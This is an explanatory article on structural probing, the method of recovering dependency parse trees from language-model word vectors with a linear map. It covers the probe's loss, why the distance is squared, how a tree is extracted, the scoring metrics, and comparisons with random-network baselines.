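# Structural probes for syntax and the choice of parse-tree target

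## What are dependency trees, and what does it mean to look for them in a language model?

Structural probing tests whether a language model's internal states contain the grammatical structure of the sentences it processes. That structure is represented as a dependency tree, in which every word but one depends on another word in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and tried it on two English models, ELMo and BERT. Researchers have since applied it to models many times larger. The method also requires dependency trees from linguists, who do not all draw the same tree for a given sentence.

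### A sentence as a tree

Dependency grammar describes a sentence through links between single words. The French linguist Lucien Tesnière wrote in *Éléments de syntaxe structurale* (1959) that the mind perceives connections between a word and its neighbours, and that these connections form the scaffolding of the sentence (cited in Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In each link, one word is the head, informally the main word of its phrase, and the other is its dependent. Exactly one word in the sentence, the root, has no head.

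*Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) uses the example sentence "the dog chased the cat from the room". Universal Dependencies (UD) is a set of annotation rules meant to work across languages. The following table shows each word's head under those rules. The last column gives the word's depth, which is the number of links, or edges, between it and the root.

| Position | Word | Head | Depth |
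|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | dog | 2 |
| 2 | dog | chased | 1 |
| 3 | chased | none (root) | 0 |
| 4 | the | cat | 2 |
| 5 | cat | chased | 1 |
| 6 | from | room | 2 |
| 7 | the | room | 2 |
| 8 | room | chased | 1 |

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Dog" and "cat" are two edges apart, because the path runs through "chased". Tree distance can differ a lot from linear distance, which is the number of positions between two words in the sentence. For example, "cat" and "from" are next to each other in the sentence but three edges apart in the tree. "Chased" and "room" are directly joined by an edge, although they are five positions apart. The eight words form 28 pairs, of which seven have tree distance 1, eight have distance 2, eight have distance 3 and five have distance 4.

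Those 28 numbers determine the whole tree except for the direction of its edges. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds it. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) states as a proposition that undirected trees and their sets of distances correspond one to one. The words' depths give the directions, because the deeper of two joined words is the dependent. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a complete dependency tree also has a label on each edge, such as "subject" or "object". Neither distances nor depths contain these labels.

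The tree records how someone understood the sentence. In the table, "room" depends on "chased", so the room is where the chase started. If the speaker meant a particular cat, the one from the room, "room" would depend on "cat" and have depth 2.

Half of the words in the example are function words. Content words (typically nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) have a meaning of their own. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, mark things like definiteness, case or tense on the content words they accompany. UD makes content words the heads and attaches function words to them, usually as leaves (words without dependents). It does this to make trees comparable across languages. Finnish, for example, has no articles and expresses "from the room" as the single word *huoneesta*, with an ending where English has a preposition. The Finnish version of the sentence therefore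 has four words and three edges, and the same three edges (subject, object, place) connect the content words in the English tree.

This is a choice, and Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, a page of the project's annotation guidelines, says that many versions of dependency grammar make the opposite one. Some decisions within UD are also conventions. In "she wanted to buy and eat an apple", the guidelines treat "buy" and "eat" as equals, but a tree cannot represent equality, so by convention the first verb becomes the head of the second. "Apple" depends on "buy" and is therefore two edges away from "eat", even though it is the object of both verbs.

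Even the choice of root can depend on the annotator's judgement. In Swedish, the verb for "could" never takes the infinitive marker *att* before "sing", which identifies "could" as an auxiliary and makes "sing" the root. The verb for "liked" requires *att* and is itself the root. With "began", the marker is optional, so De Marneffe and colleagues write that annotators must make a "somewhat arbitrary choice", which determines whether "began" or "sing" is the root.

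A treebank is a collection of sentences with their trees. UD's November 2020 release had 183 treebanks for 104 languages. Work on English structural probes mainly uses the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank and UD's English Web Treebank. Researchers convert the Penn Treebank's phrase-structure annotation into dependency trees by rule.

### Words as vectors

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, and nothing in it looks like a tree. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It then revises the vectors layer by layer. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, so our eight-word sentence, at one token per word, yields 96 vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026),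 in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe a transformer as keeping one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Researchers can copy the vector at any stage. Vigneaux and colleagues copy it at 26 stages in this version of BERT, whereas Hewitt and Manning used the output of the twelve layers.

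Older methods such as word2vec give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. All three occurrences of "the" in the example would have the same vector, so it could not be used to determine which "the" belongs to "dog" and which to "room". A word's place in a tree depends on the sentence, so only a vector that varies with the sentence can encode it. Language models compute such contextual vectors.

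In ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, a word's vector depends on the words on both sides of it. ELMo uses a recurrent network (an LSTM), which processes the sentence word by word, and BERT uses a transformer, which relates all the words to one another through self-attention. Today's decoder models, including the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, are transformers that learn to predict the next token, and each of their vectors depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

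In a decoder model, the vector for "dog" is the same whether "chased" or "slept" follows, so information linking the noun to the verb can't appear before the verb's vector. Most of the evidence, however, comes from older encoder models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models that had appeared by July 2025, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Some researchers have moved on to decoder models. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) studies 13 of them, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

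Treebanks annotate words, but models work on tokens, so a model may split "chased" into two pieces, each with its own vector. The usual solution is to average the vectors of the pieces, as Hewitt and Manning do, and Chen and Chin as well. Vigneaux and colleagues match tokens to treebank words character by character and take a weighted average. Hewitt and Manning note that averaging may lose information, so their results for BERT are a lower bound.

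A language model's vectors might contain traces of dependency trees because representing the links between words could help the model predict text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A model would better predict how the story continues if its internal states linked "was" to "chef" rather than to "store". In the post's tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store" is four edges away. The example makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it, since a model might also predict well from word associations and word order.

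### What a probe is

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from the vectors of a larger model. The researcher passes annotated sentences through the larger model, stores the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe on them while the larger model's parameters stay frozen. The probe is then scored on sentences kept out of its training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that this score depends on the larger model, the data used to train that model, the probe, and the probe's annotated dataset, so it does not measure the larger model alone.

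In the simplest case, the property is a label on a single word, such as "noun", and the probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest result. A tree is harder to predict because it involves all the words at once. The structural probe instead predicts a number for each pair of words. It is a linear map, trained so that the squared distance between two words' mapped vectors is close to the distance between those words in the tree.

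ELMo and BERT were trained without parse trees, either as input or as answers to learn from, but the probe needs them. A vector of 768 numbers has no labels showing which combinations of numbers bear on grammar, and countless linear maps would each produce some set of distances. The researcher uses annotated trees to find the map whose distances fit the trees. The trees also define success, since the researcher scores the probe against further trees from the same treebank.

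Researchers train a probe much as they train a parser, a program that learns from a treebank to produce trees for new sentences. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) says the main difference is the researcher's goal, which is to get the best trees from a parser but to learn about the vectors from a probe. This is why researchers prefer weak probes. Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse more accurately than their linear map, but they wanted to support the narrower claim that the distances are a simple geometric property of the vector space.

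### Recovering, using, representing

If a probe does well on new sentences, the result directly shows only that a probe of that kind can recover the tree from the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the same rule for probes in general, that high accuracy means the property can be decoded from the activations. It adds that low accuracy is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

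The claim that a dependency tree can be recovered from a model's vectors is modest, since a good parser can already work out the tree from the sentence's text alone. Nor does carrying information require a cognitive system. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates this with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. A successful linear probe also shows that the vectors hold the information about the dependency tree in a form that takes very little computation to extract.

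Saying that a model uses the tree means that changing the tree information in its vectors would change its output. A probing score cannot establish this because, as Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the model and the probe separately, and the model's original task plays no further part once the vectors are stored. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, illustrate how a model could encode information without using it. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A probe might correctly recover John from the model's vectors for the second sentence while the model still answers "Mary", the nearer name. Chen and Chin also distinguish changes to the vectors that alter later vectors inside the model from changes that alter the model's behaviour, and evidence for the first effect does not establish the second.

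The word "represents" causes the most confusion because it has a weaker and a stronger sense. In machine learning, any internal vector counts as a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their requirements into three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its internal state incorrectly represents "waltzes" as a verb.

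*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar criteria for information and use but drops the criterion for error, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success, so accuracy or inaccuracy alone explains nothing. This disagreement matters little for parse trees, because both accounts require that the model use the information. "The model represents the tree" is therefore a stronger claim than "a probe recovers the tree", and no probing score is enough to establish it. Writers on probing often move from one claim to the other by using the word "encodes".

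### Compared with which tree, and with which baseline?

Any score for recovery raises two questions, and most disagreements about structural probes come down to one of them.

The correct tree for a sentence depends partly on the annotator's choice of grammar. Some grammars make a preposition the head of its noun, so that "from" depends on "chased" and "room" depends on "from". Under that choice, six of the seven edges in the example still join the same words, but 15 of the 28 distances change by one. Hewitt and Manning saw an advantage in using distances here, because a model's vectors can differ from the annotators on such "somewhat arbitrary decisions" and still match roughly the same overall structure. The match is only approximate, however. Probes trained on different sets of trees have different targets, so a gap between their scores may reflect the model or the trees.

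A probe's score has no meaning without a baseline. Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In the example sentence, joining each word to the next requires no knowledge of English, yet it gets four of the seven edges right: "the" with "dog", "dog" with "chased", "the" with "cat" and "the" with "room". A probe that recovers five edges therefore finds only one more than this word-order baseline.

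Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines with features that would help in training a parser but could not parse by themselves. One such baseline is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language but still mixes information from surrounding words into each vector. A probe trained on annotated trees can use that information. Another comparison keeps the trained network but trains the probe on arbitrary labels, to measure how much the probe can memorise on its own.

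## How does a structural probe turn word vectors into a tree?

A structural probe matches distances between word vectors to distances in a parse tree. The method is based on what *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls the "syntax distance hypothesis", that there is a linear transformation of the vector space under which distances between word vectors encode parse trees. Training the probe means searching for that transformation.

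The hypothesis requires every pair of words to be the right distance apart, whereas a parser only has to find each word's head. Hewitt and Manning argue that these distances matter for grammar. For example, an English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns stand between them, and the verb is closer to its subject than to those nouns in the tree.

In the example sentence "She ate green apples", "ate" is the root, "she" and "apples" depend on it, and "green" depends on "apples".

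### Distance after a linear map

Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the model's vectors for the words in positions i and j, each with m numbers. The probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns. Multiplying B by a vector h gives a new vector Bh with k numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the original m. The predicted distance between the two words is

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe computes the squared distance between two word vectors by subtracting one from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and adding up the squares of the k resulting numbers. The result is never negative and is the same in both directions, as a tree distance must be.

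B is needed because a word's vector encodes much more than grammar. If a model gave "ate" the vector (0, 0, 0, 5) and "she" the vector (1, 0, 0, −2), where the last number had nothing to do with syntax, the squared distance between them would be 1 + 49 = 50. A matrix that keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth reduces this to 1, which is the tree distance. Real models don't separate grammar this neatly, so each row of B can combine all m numbers.

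The entries of B are the probe's only parameters. Hewitt and Manning use a square matrix in their main experiments, which has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries for the smaller BERT. The same matrix has to work for every sentence. If each sentence had its own matrix, the hypothesis would be trivial, because some matrix could fit any tree exactly as long as the sentence's word vectors were linearly independent.

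We can also describe the probe as a different way of measuring distance between the model's original vectors. With A = BᵀB, the formula becomes (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀA(hᵢ − hⱼ). White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that this makes structural probing a case of metric learning, the general problem of learning a distance function from examples.

### Training on distances and depths

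To bring the predicted distances close to those in the annotated trees, training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here s is a sentence, |s| is its number of words, and d_T is the tree distance between words wᵢ and wⱼ. The formula sums absolute differences, so it is an L1 loss, and an error of 2 adds twice as much to the loss as an error of 1. Dividing by |s|² gives all sentences equal weight. A 40-word sentence has 1,600 ordered pairs and a four-word sentence has 16, so without the division the longer one could count a hundred times as much.

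Suppose the probe predicts a squared distance of 3 between "she" and "apples", whose tree distance is 2, and predicts every other distance correctly. The double sum includes this pair twice, once in each order, so the sentence's loss is 2/16 = 0.125.

The loss formula differs slightly between papers. The version in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* lacks the absolute-value bars, and minimising it as written would make the predicted distances as large as possible. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* prints the loss with an unsquared distance but explains in a footnote that its experiments use the squared distance.

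Hewitt and Manning adjust B by gradient descent on batches of 20 sentences, for at most 40 passes through the data. After each pass they compute the loss on separate development sentences, and if it has not reached a new low, they cut the step size to a tenth. They train a separate probe for each layer of the model. More recently, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

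No step in this procedure builds a tree. Even so, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* argues that a tree a researcher later finds in the distances did not necessarily come from the model, because the training data still contains the annotated trees, rewritten as tables of distances.

Because distances leave out the direction of the edges, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict each word's depth. It uses a single vector at a time and takes the squared length of the mapped vector:

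‖Bhᵢ‖² = (Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhᵢ)

The loss is the absolute difference between this number and the word's depth, summed over the sentence's words. The researchers divide it by |s| instead of |s|², because a sentence has only one depth per word.

A vector's length is its distance from the origin, the point whose coordinates are all zero. A perfect depth probe would therefore map the root of every sentence to the origin, because the root's depth is zero. The distance probe doesn't have to do this, because moving all of a sentence's mapped vectors by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a matrix that gives perfect distances can give useless depths.

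### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this consistently worked better, and they left the reason as an open question. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric explanation, which starts from the fact that ordinary distance cannot reproduce most trees.

In "the dog chased the cat from the room", the verb "chased" has three dependents: "dog", "cat" and "room". Each is one edge from "chased" and two edges from each of the others. Suppose that points in space had exactly these distances, without squaring. The path from "dog" to "cat" through "chased" would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the direct distance, so "chased" would lie on the straight line between them, at the midpoint. By the same argument, it would also be the midpoint between "dog" and "room". "Cat" and "room" would then be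 the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2. This problem arises in any number of dimensions and for any word with three or more edges, counting the edge to its own head, so ordinary distance works only for trees that form a single chain.

Squared distance works for every tree. The construction places the root at the origin and gives each edge its own unit vector, a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each word's position is its head's position plus the vector of the edge between them. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ as the three perpendicular unit vectors, the example becomes:

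- ate = 0
- she = e₁
- apples = e₂
- green = e₂ + e₃

In coordinates, these are the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), all corners of a cube. The table gives the six distances.

| Pair | Difference | Ordinary distance | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, ate | e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ate, apples | −e₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| green, apples | e₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| she, apples | e₁ − e₂ | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
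| ate, green | −e₂ − e₃ | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| she, green | e₁ − e₂ − e₃ | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

The squared lengths of the four vectors are 0 for "ate", 1 for "she", 1 for "apples" and 2 for "green", which are the words' depths.

This tree happens to be a chain (she, ate, apples, green), so four equally spaced points on a line would also have reproduced it with ordinary distance. In "She quickly ate green apples", however, the verb has three dependents, and ordinary distance fails as it did for "chased". The perpendicular construction still works if we add one more direction, e₄, for "quickly". The new word is then at squared distance 1 from "ate", 2 from "she" and "apples", and 3 from "green", which matches the tree.

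The general proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. If each edge in the tree is a unit step at right angles to all the others, the squared straight-line distance between the ends of a path equals the number of edges in it. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions, one per edge, and a language model's vectors have far more than that for any sentence of normal length.

Coenen and colleagues also considered powers other than the square. They prove that for any power below 2, some tree does not fit, because a head can have too many dependents. The dependents all lie at distance 1 from the head and must be far from each other, but they cannot all be far enough apart if there are many of them. Among k unit vectors, the closest two have a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). If distance to the power 1.5 had to equal tree distance, two dependents of the same head would need a squared distance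 of about 2.52, but with five dependents the closest pair can reach only 2.5. For powers above 2, an older theorem guarantees that the points exist, but the researchers know of no simple description of where they lie.

A network could get approximately the right squared distances by placing each word at a random step from its head. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the network would not have to reserve an exactly perpendicular direction for every edge. If the steps are Gaussian and there are 768 dimensions, the typical error is about 5% of the tree distance. Each step depends only on a word and its head, so the arrangement can arise without an overall plan.

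This explains how vectors could hold a tree, but it doesn't establish that BERT's vectors do so this way. Coenen and colleagues applied a structural probe to layer 16 of the larger BERT and measured the squared lengths of the edges, which would all be 1 in the ideal construction. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Edges to verb particles (as in "give up") were among the shortest, and edges to passive auxiliaries were among the longest. The researchers take these regular differences as a sign that BERT's syntactic representation has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. The differences may instead come from how far apart the words in each relation usually are in a sentence.

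A drawback of squaring is that the probe can predict distances that no tree could have. For example, three equally spaced points on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, but in a tree, two words that are each one edge from a third can be at most two edges apart. Hewitt and Manning note that taking the square root afterwards gives a proper distance again. This keeps the distances in the same order, so the resulting tree and all the scores they report stay the same.

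### Reading the tree off the distances

To get a tree from the probe's predicted distances for a new sentence, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words without forming a loop and has the smallest possible total distance along its edges. This step is needed because the predictions are decimals and perhaps none of them is exactly 1, whereas the edges of an annotated tree are the word pairs at distance 1. The following predictions for "She ate green apples" are invented for illustration.

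| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| she, ate | 1 | 1.2 |
| ate, apples | 1 | 1.4 |
| green, apples | 1 | 0.8 |
| ate, green | 2 | 1.9 |
| she, apples | 2 | 2.3 |
| she, green | 3 | 2.9 |

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* uses Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and repeatedly adds the remaining word that is closest to a word already in the tree. If it starts from "she", it first adds "ate", at a distance of 1.2. It then adds "apples", which is 1.4 from "ate", and finally "green", which is 0.8 from "apples". The three edges are correct, although every predicted distance is wrong. The spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so a probe that doubled all of them would produce the same tree.

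An error that changes the order of the predicted distances can change the tree. If the prediction for "ate" and "green" were 0.7 instead of 1.9, the tree with the smallest total distance would join "she" to "ate", "ate" to "green" and "green" to "apples". It would lose the edge between the verb and its object and become a chain of the four words in sentence order.

The loss and the spanning tree also depend on different distances. A 25-word sentence has 300 pairs of words, but its parse tree has only 24 edges. The loss depends on all 300 distances, most of them between words that no edge joins, while the spanning tree depends mainly on whether the shortest distances are in the right order.

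### Adding direction

The spanning tree has edges but no heads. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined the distance and depth probes to obtain a directed tree. Their procedure gives every possible arc from a head to a dependent a score:

1. If the proposed head has a smaller predicted depth than the dependent, the score is the negative of the predicted distance between them.
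2. Otherwise, the score is minus infinity, which rules the arc out.
3. An artificial root has a single arc, with score 0, to the word with the smallest predicted depth.

The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the directed tree with the highest total score. Normally, it chooses the best incoming arc for each word and repairs any loops that result. Loops cannot occur here because every permitted arc leads from a shallower word to a deeper one, so a word's head is the closest word that is shallower than it.

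Suppose the depth probe predicts 0.1 for "ate", 0.9 for "she", 1.3 for "apples" and 1.8 for "green". "Ate" has the smallest depth, so it becomes the root. "She" attaches to "ate", the only shallower word. "Apples" can depend on "ate" at distance 1.4 or on "she" at distance 2.3, so it attaches to "ate". "Green" can depend on any of the other three and attaches to the closest, "apples", which gives the correct tree.

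Now suppose the predicted depth of "green" is 1.1, which makes it shallower than "apples". "Green" can no longer depend on "apples", so it attaches to "ate", and "apples" attaches to "green". Misordering two depths produces two wrong heads, even though the distances haven't changed and their minimum spanning tree is still correct. Kulmizev and colleagues train the two probes separately, and neither is trained to predict heads.

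*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) sets edge directions from the root alone. It uses a linear classifier to pick the word most likely to be the root, then points all edges of the spanning tree away from it. A wrong root reverses only the edges on the path between it and the true root. In the paper's comparison on 13 treebanks, the method of Kulmizev and colleagues got about 3 percentage points more heads right on average when the training and test sentences were in the same language.

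### The scores and what they leave out

Five scores appear in most of this research.

| Score | Definition | Errors that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) | Share of the annotated tree's edges that the predicted tree contains | Wrong directions |
| Unlabelled attachment score (UAS) | Share of words given the correct head | Confusing a subject with an object |
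| Distance Spearman | How well the predicted distances match the order of the true distances | Wrong directions; distances that are all too large or too small by the same factor |
| Depth Spearman, or norm Spearman | How well the predicted depths match the order of the true depths | Attaching a word to the wrong head at the right depth |
| Root accuracy | Share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root | Any error that leaves the root in place |

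The difference between UUAS and UAS can be large. If a probe finds all three edges of "She ate green apples" but takes "apples" as the root, its UUAS is 100%, but its UAS is 50% because only "she" and "green" have the correct head. Neither score gives partial credit, so attaching a word to its head's closest neighbour lowers the score as much as attaching it to a word at the other end of the sentence. Both scores also give an edge between an article and its noun, which are often adjacent, the same weight as an edge between a verb and a distant subject.

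Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists are ordered, from 1 for the same order to −1 for opposite orders. For distances, Hewitt and Manning compute it separately for each word, using that word's true and predicted distances to the other words. They average the results over all sentences of the same length, and then over the lengths from 5 to 50 words. The paper's code, *structural-probes*, averages in the same two stages. Each length therefore counts equally, so a few very long sentences can affect the score as much as hundreds of ordinary length.

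A nearly perfect probe can still have a rank correlation below 1, because tree distances are whole numbers and often tie, whereas predicted distances almost never do. For example, "ate" is one edge from both "she" and "apples" and two edges from "green". If the probe predicts 1.01, 1.02 and 2.00, the correlation for "ate" is only 0.87, because the predictions break the tie between "she" and "apples".

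A high distance correlation does not guarantee a correct tree, either. In the faulty example above, where the verb lost its object, the distances from "she" to the other three words were still in the correct order.

Depths contain even less information about which word depends on which. If "green" depended on "she" instead of "apples", all four words would keep their depths, so the depth correlation could be perfect despite the error. Root accuracy measures only one word per sentence, and the word itself can be a strong clue that it is the root. In Hewitt and Manning's tests, vectors with no information about context were enough to find the root in 54% of sentences.

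The choice of score can decide which of two probes looks better. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same matrix B but a loss that compares whole trees. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. Each did better on the score closest to its training objective. When the researchers turned both sets of predictions into trees and measured distances in those trees, the gap in correlation almost disappeared. They tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because parsing researchers already understand it well.

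White and colleagues found a similar difference between the two metrics with a non-linear probe, which had the best UUAS in all six languages they tested but the best distance correlation in only two. Their probe's distances cannot exceed a fixed limit, so it separates near words from far ones better than it ranks the far ones by distance.

Papers treat punctuation differently, which makes their scores harder to compare. Treebanks place commas and full stops in the tree largely by convention. Hewitt and Manning ignore punctuation when they compute UUAS and root accuracy, but do not mention doing so for the two correlations. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues include it in both training and evaluation because they are interested in the full parsing task.

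Counting punctuation can change a probe's UUAS considerably. Suppose a probe joins the words of "She ate green apples." in sentence order, which gets two of the three edges between words right. Its UUAS is 67% without the full stop. Counting the full stop raises the score to 75% if the probe attaches it correctly and lowers it to 50% if it doesn't.

Even scores within one paper may be calculated over different tokens. Agarwal and colleagues leave punctuation and the root out of UUAS, but include both in the UAS of another probe, which they train to pick each word's head. That probe's UAS was generally higher than the UUAS of their structural probes. They attribute the difference to the probe having learned the direction of the edges, but some of it may come from the extra tokens.

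## How much of the tree comes out of trained networks, and how much out of untrained ones?

A structural probe recovers about 80% of the edges in an English parse tree from BERT's vectors, and about 60% from a network whose contextual layer has random weights. Both figures come from Hewitt and Manning's 2019 experiment, and later researchers have repeated the comparison on other networks.

### The 2019 experiment

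Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the *Wall Street Journal* sentences of the Penn Treebank. The trees followed Stanford Dependencies, an annotation scheme for English. They probed a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words, the 12-layer BERT-base, and the 24-layer BERT-large.

They compared these networks with four baselines:

1. The linear chain joins every word to the next one. It involves neither a network nor a trained probe.
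2. The context-free embeddings are the vectors that ELMo computes from each word's spelling alone.
3. The decaying average replaces each of these embeddings with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the sentence. The weight halves with every position of distance, so a direct neighbour counts half as much as the word itself.
4. The random BiLSTM passes the embeddings through one recurrent layer that runs over the sentence in both directions. This layer is as wide as ELMo's (1,024 numbers per word), but its weights are random.

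| Vectors | UUAS | Distance Spearman | Root accuracy | Depth Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Context-free ELMo embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
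| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The context-free embeddings recover far fewer edges than the chain because they contain no word order. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", the three vectors for "the" are identical, so any probe puts them at distance 0 from one another. The minimum spanning tree then joins them to each other first, and those two edges are wrong. The decaying average adds some word order and recovers slightly more edges than the chain.

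BERT-large at layer 15 scores 33.6 UUAS points higher than the chain and 22.7 points higher than the random BiLSTM. The random BiLSTM beats the chain by 10.9 points, so about a third of BERT-large's gain over the chain is available without training the layer that mixes the words.

The random BiLSTM does relatively better on the correlations than on identifying edges and roots. Its distance correlation is just over halfway from the chain's to BERT-large's. For depth, the context-free embeddings are a better starting point than the chain, which always takes the first word as the root. The random BiLSTM closes 59% of the gap between their depth correlation and BERT-large's, but only 29% of the gap in root accuracy. This may be because position and word class are enough to put most words in roughly the right order, while a correct edge or root requires picking out one exact word. These shares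 are only a rough guide, since a point may be easier to gain at 50 than at 80.

The 22.7 points also do not measure the effect of training BERT, because the random BiLSTM has ELMo's embeddings and the kind of layer ELMo uses, whereas BERT is a transformer with different embeddings, more layers and different training text. The like-for-like comparison is between the random BiLSTM and ELMo's first layer, which Hewitt and Manning say have the same representational capacity. In that comparison, training raises UUAS by 17.2 points, from 59.8 to 77.0.

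The random BiLSTM's own weights were untrained, but its input embeddings came from the trained ELMo and contained whatever ELMo had learned about individual words. A network with random weights throughout might have scored lower, but the experiment did not include one.

In Hewitt and Manning's results, the best transformation for the random BiLSTM fits the tree distances clearly worse than the best one for ELMo or BERT, but much better than the chain does. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which says that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines".

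### Why a random network scores at all

Random weights scramble the information in a sentence without destroying it. A random layer applies the same function to every sentence, and with 1,024 numbers per word it almost never gives two different words the same vector, so the probe can still distinguish an article from a verb. The layer also mixes each word with its surroundings, and a word's influence normally fades with distance, so the vectors roughly encode which words are near each other.

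The probe supplies the rest, because it learns from annotated trees which words tend to be close in the tree. In English, even a little of this knowledge makes the tree much more accurate. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", the chain gets four of the seven edges right. We can add one rule, that a word standing before an article links to the noun after the article instead. This links "chased" to "cat" and "from" to "room", which brings the number of correct edges to six. The rule needs only word class and word order. When Hewitt and Manning inspected the trees from the random BiLSTM, they found mostly simple deviations from the chain.

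If the probe's training matters this much, a random network should do badly without it. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) extracts trees from BERT without training a probe. It measures how much hiding one word from BERT changes the vector for another, then builds a tree from these influences. With random weights, this method found the correct head for 16.9% of words in short *Wall Street Journal* sentences and 10.2% in PUD, a UD treebank. With BERT's trained weights, it found 58.6% and 41.7%.

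These scores are for directed trees, so they are not comparable with the UUAS figures above. They suggest that a random transformer has little tree structure of its own, and that its respectable probing scores depend on the annotated trees. Control tasks, which replace the trees with arbitrary labels, test the probe's contribution more directly. The trained BERT was better at finding edges than at finding their direction. On PUD, it beat a chain only modestly in the share of correct heads, but by 12.2 points in UUAS, which ignores direction.

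### Random transformers

The 2019 table contains no randomly initialised BERT, but Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) tested one in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They started with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model of BERT-base's size trained on text in 104 languages. They kept its trained embeddings and position codes, but redrew the weights of its attention layers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then trained structural probes on UD trees in 11 languages. The table gives UUAS for seven of the languages and the average for all 11.

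| Language | Linear chain | Random layers | Trained mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 |
| Average of 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 |

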